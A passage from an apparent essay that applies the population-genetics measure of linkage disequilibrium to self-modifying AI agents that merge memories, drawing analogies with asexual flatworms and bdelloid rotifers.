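| Mendel Gödel Machine | In up to 45% of births once the archive allows it | Yes | Test scores and the path of one habit |
| Gilestro's six-generation experiment | Up to one merge per generation | In one variant | Accuracy and refused merges |

Only the last three combine repeated exchange with selection, and none of them appears to report linkage disequilibrium or anything equivalent. Measuring it would be hard in Gilestro's case, because he had three lineages and by the sixth generation all had learned the same six skills, leaving no variation to measure. The Mendel run created 24 new agents, and its best one was three steps from the start. With so few agents, the correlation between two unrelated habits would vary by about 0.2 through chance alone.

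Group-Evolving Agents offers the best opportunity to test this. The researchers already know which tools appeared on which branches in two populations of 60 agents, one with sharing and one without. The same records could show whether tools from different branches occur together more freely when agents share. The test would have to allow for selection, which creates new associations between tools. When a system keeps building on its best agents, everything in those agents' scaffolds spreads together, useful or not, much as rapid growth of a few types made the meningitis bacterium look clonal.

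Biologists have used this kind of test to look for hidden sex. *Stepwise emergence of recombination suppression precedes fissiparous asexuality* examines the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea*, in which some populations reproduce by splitting in two. These populations seemed to suffer surprisingly little from being asexual, which rare bouts of sex could have explained. But linkage disequilibrium hardly fell with distance along the genome in a wild population that reproduces by splitting, while it fell steeply in a sexual population. The paper concludes that the splitting worms were probably truly asexual.

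A fall in linkage disequilibrium with distance doesn't prove that a population is sexual. *Mitotic gene conversion can be as important as meiotic conversion* discusses the bdelloid rotifers, in which nobody has ever seen a male. Their linkage disequilibrium falls with distance, perhaps because DNA recombines within each animal's own cells. They may also have sex that biologists have missed.

Agents can produce a false positive even more easily, because they can rewrite their own memories. Suppose that in each generation 10% of agents replace their payment deadline based on recent experience, regardless of their other notes, and that the mix of deadlines in the population stays the same. The association between the deadline and any other entry then falls by 10% per generation, the same rate as in the table for one merge in five births, even though no agents have exchanged anything. Agents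 on the same model that read the same emails will also write many of the same notes independently, as both copies of the invoice assistant did with the accountant's new address. A convincing test would therefore need records of where each item came from, as well as the statistics.

There seem to be no published figures, for assistants that people use, on the share of agents that come from merges, how distantly related the merging agents are, or how much of a memory passes in an exchange. The decay calculation depends on all three. No one has shown that merged assistants do better work over many generations than assistants that only fork, or that firms copy them more often. Developers who store agents' memories in Git could count the merges from the existing history, except where they squash branches or let a model rewrite the files without recording its sources.
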